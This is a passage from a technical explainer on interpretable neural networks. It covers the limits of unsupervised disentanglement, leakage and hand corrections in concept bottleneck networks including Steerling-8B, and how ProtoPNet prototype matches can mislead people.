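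The theorem still allows a β-VAE to separate the factors in some cases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on *inductive biases*, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and on whether these suit the data. A standard encoder supplies one such bias because it gives each unit a separate σ and so can't represent correlated uncertainties. If σ is 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size, for example, the corresponding uncertainties about u and v are correlated. The objective can therefore favour some axes even though the images do not. This may help explain the result on the simple shapes, but nothing guarantees that the favoured axes are ones a person would name.

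### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well these preferences work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models with the same basic architecture, using six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven sets of images. For each method and image set, they tried six penalty strengths, each with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Three of the image sets were variants of the simple shapes with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background.

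They scored every model on six measures of separation and calculated how much of the variation in scores each choice explained, averaged over measures and image sets:

| Source of variation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Method | 37% |
| Penalty strength, in addition to the method | 22% |
| Random seed | 41% |

A lucky seed with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky seed with a good one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and penalty strengths matter more than the choice of method. This is true of the two combined, which explained 63% of the variation, but penalty strength alone explained less than the method did. These shares depend on the range of strengths they tried. The seed's share matters most for interpretability, because someone who trains a single model can't know whether it is a good one.

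The study found no reliable way to pick good models without labels. Neither the reconstruction error nor the training objective consistently predicted separation. Settings that scored best on one image set beat or equalled a randomly chosen model on another set only 59.3% of the time when both sets were scored with the same measure, and 54.9% when the measures differed. Guessing would give about 50%.

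With most of the methods, increasing the penalty made the noisy values that the decoder receives less correlated. Unexpectedly, it generally made the units' means more correlated with each other, and researchers normally use those means as the representation.

The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) concludes that every existing measure of whether a network has recovered the true factors can mislead.

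### What can rule out the rotation

The theorem assumes that the training program receives only separate, unlabelled images. Any information that distinguishes the original axes from the diagonals can let the program pick out the original axes.

In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four image sets and found that 100 labelled images (0.01% to 0.5% of each set) were enough to pick out good models. This still worked when the labels were rough, when 10% of the label values were random, and, somewhat less well, when only two factors had labels. Adding the labels to the training objective worked better than using them only to choose between finished models.

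They also point out that a person who inspects the pictures and picks the best model is supplying supervision, which researchers should state openly. Higgins and colleagues' advice to choose β by eye is an example. When labels are used, a person has decided which factors the units should represent, but this method needs far fewer labels than a concept bottleneck network, which normally learns from images with full concept labels.

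Suppose two pictures show the same ball in different positions. Only the position unit changes in the first model, while both units change in the rotated model. If most pairs of images differ in only a few factors, the first model represents them with fewer changes. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, knowing how many factors changed is enough to separate the factors, even without knowing which ones changed. One condition is that the pattern of changes must make it possible to single out each factor. If position and size always changed together, for example, the pairs could not separate them.

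Their practical method doesn't need the number of changes either. It encodes both images and measures how much each unit's distribution differs between them. It sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest difference, and for each unit below the threshold, it replaces the two distributions with their average. For example, if four units differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, the threshold is 1.55, so the first three units each get the same distribution for both images and only the fourth can account for the change.

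Researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images, across five image sets. The models trained on pairs separated the factors clearly better, especially when fewer factors changed within a pair. The error in reconstructing the pairs also helped predict which models would be useful for later tasks, so people could choose a model without labels. One set consisted of real photographs of a robot arm, which is more encouraging than another set of drawings would have been. But the researchers built the pairs using the known factors, whereas in an ordinary video the arm, the lighting and the background might all change at once.

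*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a theory of what limited supervision can guarantee when it takes the form of matched pairs, labels for only some factors, or pairs ranked by one factor, such as two balls ranked by size.

A network can also learn by predicting one observation from a related one, such as the next frame of a video. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) applied this to pairs of computer-rendered images with 11 factors, some of them causally linked across the pair. The network recovered most of the linked factors, but only up to an affine map, so each unit could still represent a weighted sum of several factors rather than a single factor.

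*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) suggests removing much of this mixing after training with independent component analysis, which looks for combinations of units that are as independent as possible. This can't separate the two normal factors above, because every rotation of them is equally independent. The paper also distinguishes learning the same representation in every run from learning one that matches the true factors. A network could learn the same mixture each time, so agreement between runs doesn't show that it has separated the factors.

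Some factors are sparse, meaning they are usually absent, such as glasses in photographs of faces. If two such factors rarely occur together, most images that contain either one have values like (1, 0) or (0, 1). The total activation, or sum of absolute values, is 1 for these images, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises it to 1.41. A penalty on total activation would therefore favour the original axes.

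Another approach allows each latent unit only a few values. Two units with five values each can represent 25 codes, which form a square grid. Rotating the grid by 45 degrees would move most of its points to disallowed values. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) uses such units and reports that separation also required weight decay.

*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) showed that a sudden change in how common a factor's values are can also reveal the axes. If balls of every size are common up to the edge of a path and rare beyond it, then on a plot of position against size, the density drops sharply along a line parallel to the size axis. After a 45-degree rotation that line is diagonal, so a network can look for axes parallel to such lines. This works even if the factors are correlated, but it only recovers which side of the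 edge a ball is on, not its exact position.

*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a training penalty and reports better scores than the methods it was compared with on all its benchmarks. The theory requires every factor to have such a jump, but many natural quantities may vary smoothly. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) avoids assumptions about how the factors are distributed and relies instead on how they act on the observations.

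### Results beyond synthetic images

Researchers can check whether a network has found the true factors only if they already know those factors, so the field still depends on artificial images. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) still used a synthetic benchmark because real images rarely come with the necessary annotations.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a box with a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters, sensors and a camera. The true factors were the five settings they controlled: the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the angles of the two filters. They tested three methods that use extra information about the factors, both on real data from the box and on a noise-free simulation of it.

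The first method used data from separate interventions on each factor. Its average correlation with the true factors was 0.891 in the simulation but only 0.285 on the real images, probably because it was sensitive to camera noise and flickering light. The second compared different views of the same settings. It recovered the colours from the camera and light sensors, but not the filter angles, even when the other view was an almost perfect reading of an angle. The third, CITRIS, used sequences over time and a record of which factor the experimenters had changed at each step. On average, its units explained only 9% of the variance in the factors they were supposed to represent, and 12% in the simulation.

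A network trained with labels could recover the angles, so they were visible in the pictures. Noise can't fully explain the failure, since the second and third methods did about as badly in the simulation. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other architectures or more data would have helped. They also left out CITRIS's original step for choosing between models, because it requires the true factors. Even so, the apparatus was simple and had five known factors, and a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to find readable units in street photographs.

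The pair-based method of Locatello and colleagues has the most encouraging results on real images. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trained it on synthetic textures with known factors, transferred it to real microscope images, and reported good separation without annotating the factors in those images. It used features from an already trained network as input instead of raw pixels, and the factors in microscope images are few and fairly well controlled. Some of those factors were unknown, so the scores could not check every unit. In ordinary photographs, the factors are numerous and tend to change together, so labelling a particular concept is still a more dependable way for a designer to get a unit for it.

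## Concept bottleneck networks

If people already know which concepts matter for a decision, they can label those concepts in the training data and train one hidden unit to represent each. A concept bottleneck network puts these units in one layer and makes its decision from their activations alone. For example, a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might have one unit for bone spurs and another for the narrowing of the joint. A radiologist could read these units and correct any that are wrong.

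Researchers built systems like this in 2009 to recognise faces and identify animals, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with a simple change to a modern image network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept's label. Training requires these labels, but the trained network predicts the concepts in new images without them.

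### Three ways to train the network

The network has two parts. The first, g, predicts the concepts from an image x, and the second, f, predicts the answer from the concepts:

predicted concepts = g(x)

predicted answer = f(predicted concepts)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels, and separately fits f to the answers with the true concept labels as its inputs.
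- *Sequential* training fits g first, then fits f with g's predictions as its inputs.
- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the total error in the concepts.

In joint training, a concept unit can depart from its label if this improves the answer enough. Suppose a change to one unit raises the concept error by 0.5 and lowers the answer error by 0.02. If λ, the weight on the concept error, is 1, the total error rises by 0.48, so training discourages the change. If λ is 0.01, the total falls by 0.015, so training encourages it. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task.

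### Knees and birds

The knee data contained 36,369 X-rays. The network predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade. The bird data contained 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Network | Knees: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
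| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary, with concepts as an extra output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues describe the bottleneck networks as comparable to the ordinary one. This is fair for knees, where the bottleneck networks did slightly better, but on birds the sequential network made about 39% more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the joint network made about 14% more. The last row shows that concept labels can improve accuracy without a bottleneck. But in that network the concepts are a separate output, so changing one has no effect on the answer.

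The concept units matched their labels well. They were wrong about 3% of the time on birds, compared with 9% when Koh and colleagues predicted the same concepts from weighted sums of an ordinary network's units. Low error rates are easy to get because any one bird lacks most of the attributes, but the concept units also had a clearly higher F1-score (0.92 against 0.77). The concepts were therefore harder to recover from the ordinary network's activations.

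The bottleneck also helped in a test with misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, compared with between 48% and 50% for the bottleneck networks. A concept such as black wings applies to several species, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the network less likely to rely on any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

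### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose f is a simple weighted sum, with every quantity graded from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs

For one X-ray, the network predicts 2 for both concepts, so the severity is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A radiologist notices that the apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets that unit to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.2. If the true grade is 1, the correction reduces the error from 1 to 0.2. The change in severity shows how the network uses bone spurs, but not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

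Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predictions with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent network had the lowest error when all ten were corrected, although it did slightly worse than the other networks when none were.

The training methods explain this difference. If g always predicts half the true grade for bone spurs, sequential training can teach f to double it. The doubling corrects g's error, but when a radiologist enters a true grade of 2, f treats it as 4. Independent training avoids this problem because f learns only from true grades. Joint training can make the problem worse. With λ at 0.01, the knee network's concepts matched their labels less closely, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

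Corrections also worked less well when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small multilayer network, even though the two were similarly accurate before corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. This is a drawback for interpretability, because a weighted sum is much easier for a person to follow.

On birds, each correction settled a whole group of concepts, since naming the wing colour settles every possible wing colour at once. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, partly because the program chose the groups at random. The second part of the joint network received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there was no obvious value to enter for "yes", and Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores in training. When they used probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose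 from 19.9% to 22.4%.

These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. The bird labels also leave out variation within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having black wings.

### How a concept unit can carry hidden information

A unit can match its label and still carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose species A and B both have black wings, and the unit for black wings outputs 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. Both values mean "yes", but the next layer can use the small difference between them:

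score for A = 100 × (activation - 0.60)

The score is 2 for a bird of species A and -2 for one of species B, which a standard formula converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the bird is an A. The network tells the species apart using a concept on which they don't differ, and a person who reads "black wings: 0.62" would not know this. If a birdwatcher sees that a species B bird's wings are clearly black and correctly sets the unit to 1, the score becomes 40 and the network wrongly gives a probability of almost 1 that the bird is an A.

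Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced problems of this kind to "soft" concept values, which can fall anywhere in a range. They also showed that making the units uncorrelated does not prevent leakage, because a unit can still encode several concepts and the units can still depend on one another. For example, if one unit takes the values -1, 0 and 1 equally often and another outputs the square of that value, the two are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second.

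*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an experiment on two artificial datasets whose concept labels gave no information about the answer. A network with soft concept values still classified the examples accurately, so the values must have carried something besides the concepts. When the experimenters rounded each value to yes or no, accuracy fell to near 0.5, as expected with uninformative labels.

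In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) examined networks trained on the same X-ray and bird collections that Koh and colleagues used. They traced concept units back to the image with post hoc methods and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. One possible reason is that every bird of a species has the same labels, so a network could recognise the species from the beak and report the correct wing colour without using the wings. Its concept accuracy would be high even for birds whose wings are hidden. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on λ, which was only 0.01 for birds.

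### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to detect from accuracy alone, because it often makes the network more accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the amount by which a network beats the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts:

leakage = network's accuracy - best accuracy from true concepts (or 0 if this is negative)

If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the network reaches 87%, the leakage is 0.07. A network that leaks but reaches only 79% would score 0, so this measure can miss a lot of leakage.

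Another approach compares amounts of information. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues (2025) distinguish extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. In the example with species A and B, the true label for black wings provides no information about the species, because it is "yes" for both. If the two species are equally common, the unit's activation provides one bit about the species, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, so the whole bit is leakage.

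*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit labelled "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict that a person is male. To detect such cases, its method ranks concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. It then trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the network's predictions of them. If the second classifier has a higher F1-score, the network's predictions contain information that the true labels do not.

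*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottlenecks, reports both kinds of extra information for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (several numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
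| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design has a leakage score near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so the low score doesn't show that it has solved the problem. A leakage score therefore needs to be paired with a check that the answer depends on the concepts at all.

### Reducing leakage

A larger λ in joint training should reduce leakage because it holds the units closer to their labels. In a preliminary experiment on artificial data, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) found that leakage fell steadily as λ rose.

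Rounding every concept to yes or no is a stronger remedy. Parisini and colleagues say these "hard" bottlenecks cannot leak by definition, because the concepts are learned without reference to the answer, while Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may persist even with hard values. Both can be right, depending on how f, the second part of the network, is trained. If a rounded unit wrongly outputs "black wings" for just one species, and f is trained on these predictions, f can use the mistake to recognise that species. It can't learn to do this from true labels, because they don't contain the mistake.

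Rounding also discards the difference between a confident prediction of 0.99 and an uncertain one of 0.51. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of this information by running the network several times with different units randomly switched off, rounding each prediction and then averaging, so seven "yes" predictions out of ten give 0.7. The predictions have to be rounded before averaging because averaging unrounded ones still seemed to allow leakage.

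Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design was misnamed, because training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. They add a penalty on any information in a unit beyond what its concept requires. In the species example, 0.62 and 0.58 both stand for "yes", so the penalty would favour making them equal.

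*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts the connections and reports less leakage as a result. The designer specifies which concepts may affect one another and which may affect each answer, so the designer has to know these relationships in advance. In the basketball example, removing the connection from "young" to "male" would stop the team name from influencing the answer through that unit.

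Some researchers think some leakage is acceptable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes benign leakage from harmful corrections. Leaked information can make up for concepts missing from the list, but a person reading the units still can't tell what that information is.

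### When labels are expensive or incomplete

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs takes a lot of expert work. One alternative is to have a language model propose the concepts and an existing image-and-text network, such as CLIP, detect them. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

1. A language model lists phrases that could help identify the classes, such as "webbed feet".
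2. A text encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. An image encoder turns the photograph into a list of the same length.
4. The similarity between the two lists becomes the activation of that phrase's unit, and a further layer predicts the class from all the activations.

Nobody has to label the photographs, but the activations now come from a large network that is itself hard to interpret. A photograph of a gull might score highly for "webbed feet" because it looks like a seabird, even if the feet are under water. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, add that language models often produce these lists of concepts from the class names alone, which biases them towards what the names suggest. Language models can also label the examples directly. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate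 how uncertain each label is so that training can account for it.

Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of concepts with an ordinary caption. A model that handles both images and text generates the caption, and a classifier receives only that text. They call the design free of leakage by construction because a person can read everything the classifier receives. But the content of the caption is still determined inside the captioning model. If the caption only names a bird's species, a person can read it but can't learn from it how the model recognised the bird.

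An incomplete list causes a different problem. If two species share all the listed attributes, no network can tell them apart using only the true concepts. The usual remedy is to add unlabelled units to the bottleneck, or a *side channel* that connects the image directly to the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes both as remedies for leakage too, because the missing information can pass through them instead of through the labelled concepts.

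A side channel of unlabelled units makes corrections less reliable. Suppose the knee network has one that adds 0.5 to the severity whenever the image appears to contain a bone spur. Setting the bone-spur unit to 0 then removes only part of that concept's effect. Koh and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and suggested penalising overlap between the side channel and the concepts. Unlabelled units also may not each have a meaning a person could name, as with the factors that autoencoders learn without labels.

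### Language models

Early concept bottlenecks for text were classifiers. Text Bottleneck Models had GPT-4 label the concepts in each text, then predicted the class with a weighted sum of those labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removes the need for GPT-4's labels and applies the design to classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples. It also extends the design to text generation, which is harder because a model that writes about any subject needs far more concepts than one that classifies film reviews.

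The largest concept bottleneck network so far is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It has 8.4 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens, whereas most language models produce one token at a time.

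In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain that they built their own set of concept labels because no suitable set existed at this scale. Their program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label passages and used it on over a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic writing.

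A transformer processes the text first, and a concept layer sits between it and the final calculation of token scores. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), this layer combines about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 unlabelled ones that the model learned itself, and a residual that holds whatever remains. Each token's score is an exact sum of their contributions. With made-up numbers, the score for "fever" might be:

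| Source | Activation | Weight towards "fever" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicine" (labelled) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Residual | | | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

Setting "medicine" to 0 lowers the score to 0.7. This accurately explains the last step, but not why the "medicine" activation was 0.9. That value comes from a transformer with billions of weights, which is as hard to interpret as any other transformer.

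Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores comes from concepts and that removing the residual has little effect on several benchmarks. The 84% figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it does not show how much of the computation uses concepts that people chose. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies some unlabelled concepts, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Researchers named these after training, so the names need the same tests as names for sparse-autoencoder features. For the labelled concepts, Guide Labs reports a detection score of 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A program labelled the training text, so the score may largely measure agreement with that program.

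Steerling-8B had a higher average score on seven benchmarks than Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and used less training computation. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a modest achievement. Madsen and colleagues also report that Steerling-8B's average was within about 10% of the averages of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

A better way to test how much the concept layer reduces performance is to train models with and without it. Madsen and colleagues did this across a thousandfold range of computation and found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale. Their measures of interpretability also improved with scale, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found no such improvement in the units of image networks. But the measures used by Madsen and colleagues include how accurately a model predicts its concept labels. The models are trained to do this, and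 larger models usually get better at what they are trained to do. The measures do not show that people find the larger models easier to understand.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave it 400 descriptions of patients, and it detected the hazard in 51 of the 144 that involved one needing attention. The correction test used the 132 hazard cases written by a physician, of which the model had detected 47 and missed 85. For each case, they set the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard to various values.

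| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Suppressing random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Suppressing the hazard concepts worked best of the five settings tried on them, which is strange if the concepts represent what their names suggest, and it did no better than suppressing random concepts. The results are close to what a model would get by ignoring the cases and guessing again. Steerling-8B originally flagged 36% of the hazards in these cases, and a model that flagged hazards at random at that rate would correct about 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. The original answers involved random sampling, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the concepts.

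Basu and colleagues had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. They calculated the average difference between its activations for detected and missed hazards, and added a multiple of this difference during generation. The largest multiple corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made the model miss only 4 of the 65 it had detected. Changing the model's sparse-autoencoder features had no effect on either group.

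This result is discouraging for Steerling-8B, but one medical task isn't enough to show whether its concepts are useful for corrections. Basu and colleagues describe its labelled concepts as medical, but they cover general text, so the list may have lacked good concepts for these hazards. Guide Labs had also released only a base model, while the Qwen model had been trained to follow instructions. A fairer comparison would use a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions and regenerate the unmodified answers to measure how often they change by chance.

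## Prototype networks

In a prototype network, each unit in one hidden layer measures how closely part of an input resembles a stored example, or *prototype*, and the network adds up these similarities to make its decision. A birdwatcher might similarly recognise a sparrow because its head looks like the head in a particular photograph. Prototypes suit properties that are easier to show than to name, whereas a concept bottleneck needs a name and labels for everything its units should represent.

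Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known design, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on bird species and car models. The network learns from images labelled only by class, so nobody has to mark parts such as heads or wings.

### From patches to a decision

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and outputs a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch.
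2. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Its unit calculates the squared distance, d², between the prototype and each of the 49 patches.
3. The unit converts the squared distances into similarities and outputs the highest one.
4. For each species, the network multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds the results. It then converts the species' scores into probabilities.

The formula in step 3 is:

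similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of 9.21, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69.

Suppose there are two species, A and B, with two prototypes each:

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head of A | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Wing of A | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Head of B | 0.20 | 1.79 |
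| Wing of B | 0.05 | 3.04 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, A scores 7.0 and B scores 4.8, which gives A a probability of about 0.90. A person can see that the wing looked more like B's, but the head's match with A outweighed it. The real bird network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. In one example from Chen and colleagues, it identified a red-bellied woodpecker partly from similarity scores of 6.5 for the head and 4.4 for the wing.

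### Tying each prototype to a photograph

Training begins with the weights in step 4 fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and -0.5 for every other species. It then adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. This reduces the classification error and the distance from each image to the nearest prototype of its own species, and increases the distance to the nearest prototype of any other species.

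At this point, a prototype is only a list of numbers, and there may be no picture that produces it, so the program replaces it with the closest patch vector from the training images of its species. For example, if a prototype is (0.4, 0.6) and the closest patch is a sparrow's head with the vector (0.5, 0.6), the prototype becomes (0.5, 0.6). This step, called *projection*, lets people view the prototype as part of a real photograph. An earlier prototype network used a decoder to draw its prototypes, but Chen and colleagues say the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. They also prove that projection doesn't change a confident correct prediction if the prototypes move only slightly and certain other conditions hold.

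Finally, training adjusts the weights in step 4, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards 0. This makes the network less likely to identify a species by ruling out others.

Chen and colleagues used the same collection of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues later used for concept bottlenecks, cropped to show only the bird. They compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks built on the same convolutional designs:

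| Convolutional design | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes improved accuracy with the two VGG designs and reduced it by up to 3.5 points with the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best networks of the time, but increased the number of prototypes a person would have to inspect from ten to 30 per species.

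### Similar vectors, different pictures

According to the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two properties but not the third, because the patch vectors come from a convolutional network that is as hard to interpret as any other, and training allows vectors to be close even when people would see no resemblance between the patches.

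Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the patches it scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They showed that either condition can fail.

Researchers produced a match that makes no sense to a person by altering a correctly classified photograph of a bird. They chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head, then adjusted the pixels so that it would match another place better. They changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to see. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach after the change, although the network still identified the right species.

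Hoffmann and colleagues used noise designed to fool the network to try to move the five most similar prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They counted a success if at least one moved, and succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0% with one based on ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, and few photographs contain such noise. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 model and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34 model.

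The other experiment used JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of a randomly chosen half of the species, which left faint marks. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixed collection, then tested them with and without the compression. The two versions of a photograph look nearly the same to a person, but without the marks, similarity to the top prototype dropped sharply and accuracy fell from about 80% to between 45% and 50%. The photographs of the other species were identical in both tests, so accuracy on the compressed half must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 points.

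The network had learned to recognise some species partly by the compression marks in their images. But a person inspecting its explanation would see one bird's head matched with another and have no reason to suspect this. The same could happen with medical scans if most patients with a disease came from one hospital. Compressing half the training images of every species largely fixed the problem, but the researchers knew to do this only because they already knew about the marks.

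A pair of patches also doesn't show whether they are similar in colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a method to explain the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet.

### Whether people can spot a wrong decision

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, using four explanation methods. Besides ProtoPNet, these included ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and GradCAM, which highlights the regions of an image that influenced an ordinary network's prediction. The bird studies hid the species' names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

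In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the right predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, they would have judged about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If the network were right 80% of the time and people believed its predictions at these same rates, about 85% of the predictions they believed would be right, only slightly more than the 80% they would get by believing every prediction.

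In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, against 25% for guessing. They did better with GradCAM, at 71.2%, even though it explains an ordinary network after training. When the network had misclassified the photograph, their accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%. Kim and colleagues did not run this version with ProtoPNet, so we don't know whether comparing several of its explanations would help people find the right species when the network is wrong.

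Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between these ratings and ProtoPNet's similarity scores. The rank correlations were -0.25 and -0.52, where negative values indicate agreement. Their p-values are consistent with only ten data points, so even a fairly strong relationship could easily have missed significance. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, which suggests almost no relationship.

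Participants still valued the explanations. On average across the methods, they said they would switch to a network without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones.

### A larger test, and attempts to close the gap

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that HIVE had tested only two prototype networks on one set of images, relied on people's ratings of vague qualities, and hid the similarity scores that the networks use. HIVE also marked patches with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network is matching the background. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the matching area more precisely and tested six prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and dogs and cats.

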